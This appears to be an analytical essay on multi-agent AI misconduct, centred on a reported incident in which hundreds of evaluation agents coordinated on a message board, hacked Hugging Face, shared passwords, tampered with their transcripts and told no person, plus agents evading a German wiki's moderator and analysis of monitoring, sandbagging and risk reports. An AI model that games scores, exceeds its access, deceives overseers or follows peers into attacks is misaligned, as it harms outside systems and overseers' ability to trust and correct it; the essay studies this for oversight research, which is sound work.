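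The stuck agents all still wanted a passing score. Within hours they had a way to work out the correct answer to any task, but they thought this wasn't enough. They had read about the test online and believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR concluded that the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the answers they had. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the scorer they imagined, and it was mainly in the hope of learning how this scorer worked that they attacked Hugging Face.

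Each of these agents seems to have cared mostly about its own score at first. That made DeepMind's agents rivals because they were racing for the same problems, but an agent that passed its ExploitGym task did not lower any other agent's score. Copies with selfish goals therefore had no reason to expose each other and good reason to share what they knew. A company that hopes rivalry will keep its agents honest has to make sure that their scores conflict.

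### Coordinators

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and far more computation left to use. The founder gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The successor reasoned that it should delegate, "not own everything", and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work to others. During its active periods, it wrote about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor.

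The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim ownership of a piece of shared work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown for vetoes, and restored the file when none came. The owner later thanked it. Another agent gave the rest of the board only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead.

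The group also ran into the problem of trust that Hammond and colleagues describe. After one agent accidentally posted as another, some began digitally signing their messages to prove who wrote them. At least 19 agents did this within a day, although one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. They never found a general way to pass the test, and METR says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped them and how much it distracted them. Still, METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

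### Agents that risked their own tasks

The group could get some of the information it wanted only from an agent willing to ruin its own chance of passing. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little computation left and urged them to volunteer. Some volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while providing useful results.

The recruiters could be forceful. After one agent promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours, another told it that it had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds, and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent weighed its remaining computation against "continuity and fairness" and decided to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment. Others backed out, including the agent that had invented one kind of risky experiment. It removed its own version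 minutes before submitting its work because it judged that the danger to its score outweighed the benefit to the group.

These sacrifices look like evidence of a strong shared goal, but a weak one would have been enough. Many volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer in the wrong way. As in the cartel model, let α be the value that an agent puts on another's success compared with its own. Suppose that it has a 1% chance of passing, and that an experiment would destroy this chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It loses 0.01 and gains

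300 × 0.01 × α = 3α

so it should volunteer if α is above 1/300. An agent with nothing to lose needs to care only very slightly about the others.

Even so, the agents seem to have cared about one another at least somewhat. They often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR did not notice any agents trying to free-ride on others' work. Explicit trades were rare, and the cooperation depended more on a general readiness to help than on exchanging favours.

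### Why nearly everyone joined the attack

At first, about 20% of the agents on the board worked on Hugging Face. After one of them showed that an attack could succeed, the share rose to over 90% within hours. This resembles Vaid's experiment, in which a colleague's accepted shortcut led most agents to break the rules.

The investigation's best-known figure is that over 90% of 533 agents joined the attack, some only briefly. All 533 had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so they had already chosen to cooperate with a group that was openly looking for ways to cheat. About 58% of the 1,200 agents that ever used the board joined the attack, but this figure probably understates their willingness, because some had stopped running before the attack began. Most of the tens of thousands of other agents in the test never found the board.

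METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list the reasons each gave for joining. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
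| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack might help them pass, and only a minority mentioned orders or loyalty. But agents may not report everything that influenced them. Check Point's agents followed their teammates' example but never gave it as a reason.

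Many agents knew that they were going beyond their task. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another told itself not to do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. By then the paused agent was treating the board as an authority, so it took the post as authorisation and carried on, although it had no reason to think that a peer could authorise anything.

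### Refusals, vetoes and silence

A few agents refused. METR describes one that recognised malicious activity and decided to avoid it. OpenAI quotes others, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Neither organisation says how many refused, but if more than 90% of the 533 joined, at most 53 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy rather than unwilling.

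Other agents objected to particular tactics while continuing to take part. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. The vetoing agent had earlier found the Hugging Face passwords and shared them with everyone. Its objection was sincere enough to stop the plan, but would have been a poor guide to what else that agent would do.

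No agent alerted a person. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Their stated reasons for not reporting included that it wasn't their task and that they had no user to tell. None looked for a way to report, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.005 chance of reporting, as in the earlier example, the chance that none would report was only about 0.2%. Either their chance of reporting was much lower, or their silence had a common cause. They had no obvious channel for reporting, which could explain much of the silence. DeepMind's agents had such a channel, and some of them used it.

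### Fooling a scorer, not people

The agents colluded in the broad sense that they broke their overseers' rules together, but they were not conspiring against safety research. In every case METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering their records wanted to trick the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people, and the clearest examples involved hiding from Hugging Face's staff. One agent, for instance, wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

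The agents tried to corrupt ExploitGym, a safety evaluation that OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. But a false pass on this test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which would tend to make the company more cautious. The same behaviour would be worse in a test of whether a training method makes a model honest, because a false pass there makes the method look better than it is. The agents could do this damage without having any opinion about the method.

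METR found that agents had altered the record of some of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the alterations it noticed were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI claims in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found the altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI gave it, so both accounts can be true only if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record.

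### Explanations for the cooperation

OpenAI blames a combination of cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In some training tasks, an agent could hand work to subagents through an official tool. OpenAI believes the model generalised from this to looking for collaborators even when it didn't have the tool.

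In May, during training, an OpenAI agent that lacked a file left a note asking whether other agents had it. Similar notes accumulated into a message board, and OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common over one of the training runs behind an internal model. OpenAI unintentionally erased the board when it rebuilt the service in early July. Within about two days, agents had created new boards without access to the old messages, so they seem to have learned a habit of leaving messages for each other rather than just stumbled on a convenient place to talk.

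Training to work as a subagent might also explain why agents obeyed messages from strangers. One OpenAI researcher suggested this to METR, which did not have permission to investigate it. But obedience can't be the whole explanation, because only a quarter of the agents in METR's sample mentioned an assignment or division of labour as a reason for joining the attack.

Reward-seeking explains more of the behaviour. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting around the limits of its environment, and that the model did this more often as training went on. Such training gives a model a clear reason to look for another route when it can't complete a task honestly. The rewards explain why the agents cheated, but not why some gave up their own chances to help others, so the training in teamwork probably mattered too.

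These explanations call for different remedies. OpenAI plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. The first remedy might prevent most such incidents if impossible tasks were the main cause, but if the model is generally inclined to help its peers, it could still join them in other misconduct.

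### Conditions that limit the lesson

OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents had already been told to break into software, so breaking into more of it was a smaller step than it would be for an agent summarising experiments. Some also had far more computation than OpenAI offers its customers. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions, the tendency to attack outside systems fell by as much as a factor of 100. Even if that reduced 700 attackers to seven, any one of them might still find a password that the rest could use.

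OpenAI's monitors, which read models' written reasoning, were not running on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring knowing what had happened, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. In late June, staff responding to an alert had linked earlier activity to an improvised message board and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

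According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts were from those seven days. The review therefore left out the message boards in training and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. METR could answer only seven agreed questions, which did not include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

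Critics of these terms say an investigation isn't really independent if the company chooses the questions, can remove non-public information, and decides whether to invite the investigators back. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computation. It acknowledges that wanting to keep companies willing to share information affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them, except where the report notes otherwise. That makes the report more informative than METR's later assessment of Anthropic, which Anthropic redacted heavily. The objection that the company chooses the questions is harder to answer, because it concerns what METR never got to examine.

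The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people also depends partly on the judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack and may have been too charitable to the agents. METR relied on Sol because there was too much material for three people to read. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and it failed to make clear that the harmless-sounding description of the malicious code was deceptive. A second instance that METR had review the case suggested the first had been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying, but it could not rule this out.

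### The German wiki and Mythos 5

Agents that were probably OpenAI's had already used a public website in a similar way. In September, Reuters reported that researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. The site had been almost inactive for years. Over six weeks, agents using 3,700 names traded test answers and discussed ways around their restrictions, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. The number of agents may not match the number of names, since one agent can use several.

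The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's is circumstantial but fairly strong. Fortune (2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and that the activity stopped soon after visits from addresses linked to the company. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* adds that about 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. None of these clues would prove much alone, since many other companies use the same service and an agent can call itself anything.

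These agents worked against a person more directly than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. A moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting their pages by hand, according to Business Today (2026). When the agents noticed that the pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, they made backups with names beginning "ZZZ". They also discussed impersonating moderators. The moderator was not their overseer, and the agents may have seen the deletions as another obstacle, but they still evaded human control of the site.

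An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had acted in good faith by working with outside experts and had disclosed relevant incidents. Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* notes that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks without making it public. The two episodes may well be separate, as OpenAI says, but could still have a common origin. OpenAI's account describes agents that learned during training to ask each other for test answers through shared websites.

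There may be more cases. After the report came out, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had an AI agent search the web for the same odd names and phrases, and within hours he shared more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). This method finds only agents that write in public and in a recognisable style.

The behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models. The UK AI Security Institute found that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs during tests of the model's cyber abilities. METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. These cases make it less convincing to attribute the behaviour to one unusual OpenAI model. They don't show whether training in teamwork caused it, since more than one company may train its models that way.

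### How the cases compare

The three cases with the most detail differ in ways that could affect how far misconduct spreads.

| Case | Shared aim | Channel | Spread | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's mathematicians | Credit for proofs, with agents racing for the same problems | Provided by the organisers | 14 of the 38 that knew about the cheating took part | 24 objected |
| Hugging Face | Passing scores, with no competition between agents | Made by the agents inside OpenAI's systems | Over 90% of the 533 already on the board joined | A few refused or vetoed tactics, and none told a person |
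| German wiki | Test answers and ways around restrictions | A public website | 3,700 names in six weeks | Hard to know, since an agent that refused would leave no edits |

The OpenAI and DeepMind percentages don't measure the same thing, so they don't show that OpenAI's agents were far more willing to misbehave. DeepMind's 38 agents included every one that noticed the cheating, whether or not it approved, but an OpenAI agent that found the board and left at once would not be among the 533. The incentives and the channels for complaint also differed. Nobody has run the two models under the same conditions, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

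None of the agents needed a lasting hidden goal. The Hugging Face incident fits Anderson's warning about shared aims that appear only in some situations. Impossible tasks seem to have triggered the aim, and hundreds of copies developed it at about the same time because OpenAI had given them the same test. Safety research could provide similar triggers. An agent that has to show a clear result on an open problem may find that it can't do so honestly, and many copies working on that problem may find this out at about the same time.

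## Whether oversight weakens as the number of instances grows

To test whether oversight weakens as the number of instances grows, researchers would have to vary only that number. They might give groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 instances of one model the same kind of safety experiments, with answers known in advance, and have the same reviewers check the work with the same tools. They could instruct the same share of instances in each group to falsify results, then compare how many false results the reviewers missed.

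Researchers testing this would also have to decide whether to add reviewers as they add instances. Ten people reviewing 1,000 instances have a hundredth of the time for each that they would have with 10, so they may do worse only because they are rushed. If the number of reviewers grows with the number of instances, the experiment tests whether a large group is harder to oversee per instance, for example because its members pass along information that no single reviewer sees. A company would want both results, since paying for more reviewing can fix the first problem but perhaps not the second.

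The closest experiments vary the number of agents, but none isolates the effect on oversight. Shen and colleagues' groups of 3 to 16 agents scored about the same on ethics regardless of size, but nobody was overseeing them. Anthropic's coding groups of 10 to 80 agents had no misconduct to catch. When Rose and colleagues increased a group from four agents to eight, their probes got worse at detecting collusion in unfamiliar scenarios. This is consistent with oversight weakening as groups grow, but either the number of colluders or their share of the group also changed.

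Companies' own tests add little evidence on this question because they usually test agents one at a time. Anderson finds only two exceptions: some basic tests of group ability for Claude Opus 5, and a simulated business contest called Vending Bench Arena.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gives the most concrete idea of how much reviewers may have to read. Three investigators had six days with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them all.

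METR had instances of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 of computation, or roughly $300 a transcript. At that price, 30,000 transcripts of the same length would cost about $9 million, although a company presumably pays less to run its own model. Speed was also a constraint, and by the third visit OpenAI had raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

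METR then had to read Sol's reports, which came to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to understand, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One instance left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which METR didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that it missed other errors.

Some of the numbers also depended on what the investigators counted. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Looser searches, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%. The search for actual tampering missed the agent that had founded the message board.

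METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. It also thinks nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR thought that reading so many transcripts of agents colluding might have given it the idea of colluding. A checker that shares the worker's aims is less trustworthy than its accuracy suggests. A model from another company would have been safer in this respect, but OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to send a competitor the transcripts of an unreleased model.

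Routine monitoring should be easier than METR's investigation, which had to reconstruct how hundreds of agents influenced one another over several days. A monitor that only has to raise an alarm can understand much less. But these agents wrote openly about attacking another company, and an agent that quietly weakened an experiment would leave reviewers less evidence.

### How the reading grows

Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could write about ten thousand times what 1,000 researchers could read, and he projects that this gap will widen if the number of agents grows as fast as the world's computing capacity for AI, which has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, 10,000 agents in September 2026 would become about 1.2 million by September 2030, and they would write about a million times what the 1,000 researchers could read.

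Nobody needs to read every word the agents write. If the 1,000 researchers did nothing but read summaries, they could read about 8,600 words a day on each of the 10,000 agents, which is a very thorough daily report. By 2030 they could read only about 70 words a day per agent, which is enough to learn that a training method failed, but probably not why the agent chose a particular measurement.

The projection holds each agent's speed constant and counts only growth in computing power. Lermen points out that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance, so the gap could grow faster. But the gap would grow more slowly if a company used its new computing power for larger models or longer experiments instead of more agents.

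Either way, people will depend on models to summarise the work, and Lermen sees two problems with this. First, people tend to stop double-checking an automated system after its first few outputs turn out well, as researchers have found in other kinds of automation. Second, to trust the summaries, people need a reliable and aligned overseer, which is one of the things alignment research is supposed to produce. A company can avoid this circularity only if it can first check the overseer on work that people can judge for themselves.

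### Safe agents in unsafe groups

Reading every transcript carefully might still not be enough. Anderson argues that a group can lack safety properties that each of its members has, and can have dangerous abilities that none of them has alone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* proved this for corrigibility under certain assumptions, and Anderson thinks it also applies to how easily people can monitor agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly argues that an organisation that controls all its own agents can't conclude that a group of them is safe just because each agent is.

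Anderson's clearest example involves human attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage by dividing the operation into tasks that looked harmless, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the overall operation. Because people planned the division, the case isn't evidence that agents would split up a harmful task this way themselves.

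Instances doing research could also bias a result without planning to. Suppose twenty instances each analyse part of an experiment, and each makes one defensible choice that favours the same conclusion. A reviewer who reads any one transcript will find a reasonable decision, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares all twenty.

The twenty choices would have to lean the same way, which would be quite a coincidence for independent researchers but might be normal for copies of one model. Anderson therefore wants companies to give more weight to the possibility that a large group of agents suddenly turns bad together. He acknowledges that such failures have many explanations, which imply different amounts of correlation between instances.

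His main case is also less clear than it looks, because the agents that found the message board before the Hugging Face attack were mostly already looking for ways to cheat. Anderson notes that the group may have appealed to them because it helped justify what they were doing, in which case it would have less influence on agents doing honest work.

Anderson also argues, more speculatively, that oversight could leave the worst groups in place. Anything that breaks up groups of misbehaving agents, whether a monitor or a routine clean-up of a server, is more likely to spare the persistent and well-hidden ones. For this to matter, some trace of a group has to outlast its members, since most instances stop when their task is done. That trace could be messages on a shared server or transcripts that end up in training data. He doesn't expect a large effect from the Hugging Face incident alone.

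### More acts, more chances to be caught

Numbers also make it harder for misconduct to stay hidden. Anthropic relies on this in its Risk Report of August 2026, a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* outlines the argument, which has four steps:

1. A model that was going to cause serious harm would probably have to try many times.
2. Many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models.
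3. The monitoring would probably catch at least one.
4. Anthropic would then probably prevent the harm.

If each step is 90% likely given the ones before it, Anthropic prevents the harm 66% of the time. If each step is 97% likely, that rises to 89%. More attempts make the second and third steps more likely.

METR used similar reasoning about the agents that tampered with their transcripts. It found only small, obvious tests. Tampering that hides itself completely is a long way from these, so METR would expect to find some partly successful attempts if agents had been working towards it. With more agents trying, there should be more failures to find. This reasoning is sound if each agent has to learn from its own mistakes, but weaker if one agent discovers a method and the others copy it. The Hugging Face agents did share their tools in this way, although METR found no sign that any of them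 had got further.

Running many instances also helps a company detect patterns that a single transcript can't show. Suppose that a model completes 16% of capabilities tasks but only 10% of equally hard safety tasks, much like the gap that OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra. A company needs about 490 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Running them could take weeks with ten agents, but might take a day with thousands. Because copies behave alike, a tendency they share would affect the average, but this method would miss a single saboteur among thousands.

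thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts the four-step argument. A warning sign is useful only if people can tell it apart from the misbehaviour that they already see and tolerate. OpenAI's staff, for example, had an alert in June but saw no need to stop the run.

thezvi also points out that Anthropic had recently missed a good deal. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when the news from OpenAI prompted it to go back and look. The three incidents were about one in 47,000, so a monitor would have had very few bad cases to find. But the argument needs monitors that catch rare cases while they happen.

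The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days. Although the attack was conspicuous, OpenAI needed at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI's monitors were off, so the delay isn't evidence of how well they work, but it does show how much the discovery depended on a victim with its own security staff. Falsifying a safety experiment involves no break-in at another company, so no outside victim would report it.

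Anthropic excludes broad sandbagging from the four-step argument, though it may be the failure that matters most for safety research. Anthropic argues separately that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that people might catch it. thezvi agrees that people would probably catch deliberate sandbagging in time, but is less confident that they would catch a model that simply lacks motivation, a problem thezvi thinks already exists to some extent. GPT-6 Astra's case supports both views, since OpenAI's monitors missed the behaviour but its staff noticed it.

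### Dissent, outside checkers and repeated experiments

A larger group is also more likely to include an instance that objects. None of the Hugging Face agents told a person, but most had come to the board looking for a way to cheat, so they may be a poor guide to what research agents would do. DeepMind's agents were not self-selected in this way, and 24 of the 38 that knew about the cheating objected.

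Training can change how agents treat one another. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this to training in business tasks and training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out of the training of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. A company that tests its models in groups may therefore be able to fix the problems it finds. But it also wants its agents to resist pressure from their peers, and training with a similar purpose seems to have contributed to the misconduct here.

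Anderson recommends using checkers from other model families, which can help even if nobody knows what has gone wrong with the first model. These checkers may still make many of the same honest mistakes as the first model, but that is less dangerous than sharing a tendency to hide something.

A company with thousands of agents has the capacity to repeat experiments. Suppose it picks 5% of its experiments at random and has people or an unrelated model redo each one from scratch. If a group of agents has falsified 50 results, there is a 92% chance that the company repeats at least one of those experiments. If a repeat exposes a false result only half the time, the chance of discovering at least one is still 72%.

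These figures depend on the share of experiments that the company repeats, so they stay the same as the number of instances grows if that share stays constant. A fixed human staff couldn't keep up with the repeats, but a second group of agents could. Oversight by random reading weakens as instances are added because the number of readers stays fixed. Being able to add agents to repeat experiments is the best reason to think that this weakening is avoidable.

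However, repeated experiments often give different results even when the agents are honest, so a mismatch doesn't prove sabotage, and someone has to find the cause. If the original agent chose a misleading measurement, repeating the experiment exactly will lead to the same wrong conclusion. Choosing which experiments to repeat at random also gives little protection when the decision to release a model depends on a single experiment. The company would have to repeat that experiment every time, preferably with people choosing the measurements.

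### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

In mid-August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The risk is that a model with extensive access inside an organisation misuses that access in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had described the alignment risk from another model, Fable 5, as very low. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

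The August report covers eight ways the harm could happen. The first two are broad sandbagging on safety research and deliberate sabotage of particular projects. Two others involve helping future misaligned models by planting weaknesses in code or poisoning training data. None of the eight is specifically about many instances acting together, although a group could carry out any of them.

For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

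risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* collects the ratings.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |

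Correlated failures mainly affect the last factor. Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances and each misbehaves on one day in a thousand. If they do so independently, about one misbehaves each day, and if the company's checkers miss a tenth of such acts, an average of 0.1 a day get through. If instead all 1,000 misbehave on the same one day in a thousand, the average is still one a day, but the same cause may also affect the checkers. If they miss 90% of the acts on that day, an average of 0.9 a day get through, nine times as many, although no single instance is more likely to misbehave. Anthropic's formula allows for this only if whoever estimates the last factor considers the day on which the checkers fail too.

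Anderson finds the report generally thoughtful and its judgement of the present risk broadly reasonable, but he criticises it on roughly this point. He believes Anthropic underestimates the risk of very widespread correlated failures in the places where they would do the most harm. He also expects many of the report's arguments to stop working as models become more capable, especially if companies train them more in groups.

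thezvi goes further and doubts that misalignment limited to particular situations is much less dangerous than the general kind, because the situation might be one in which the model is confident that nobody is testing it. The Hugging Face incident suggests another such situation, in which a model sees that its peers have already started.

Anthropic's February risk report and its April report on Mythos Preview each have a section called "Limited opportunity for collusion." The February report also has a section on what keeps complex plans and situation-dependent misalignment from spreading.

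Some of the most relevant evidence came later, in early August, when the UK AI Security Institute announced that instances of Mythos 5 had coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts created by other agents. Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the August rating covers, but Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of that incident when it published the report. In the break-ins during its own evaluations, Anthropic found that each involved a single instance and that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents. Both findings can be right if Claude looks for other agents only in some situations, and a company would have to run tests to learn which ones.

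The rating also depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are not very good at acting in secret. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The claim is probably true for now, and thezvi agrees. But a large group may not need much secrecy if nobody reads what its members write, and the Hugging Face agents planned their attack in plain words.

### How OpenAI and METR treat groups

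OpenAI has responded to the attack mainly by restricting access. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company was tightening network access, permissions and the isolated environments its agents run in. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began to rewrite its safety rules. These restrictions should close some of the routes agents used to find one another. They would do less to prevent collusion between research agents that the company has deliberately connected, such as a worker and its checker.

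METR comes closest to assessing groups as such. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion is that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", METR's term for a set of agents that run autonomously without people knowing. This conclusion is about what agents could start, not how likely they are to do it. The danger to safety research is also different, because those agents would be running with the company's full knowledge and doing the work it assigned.

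The Frontier Risk Report also documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. In some of them, agents made up results or tried to hide what they had done. These incidents show that such behaviour is not confined to one company. Determining whether it becomes more common per agent as companies run more of them would require knowing how many agents were running and what share of their misconduct went unnoticed, as well as the number of incidents.

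After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations of the most serious incidents. It wants investigators to ask whether instances colluded and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would need to run the models involved and search the training data for similar behaviour, which METR expects could take weeks or months. METR had much less access in its own investigation at OpenAI.
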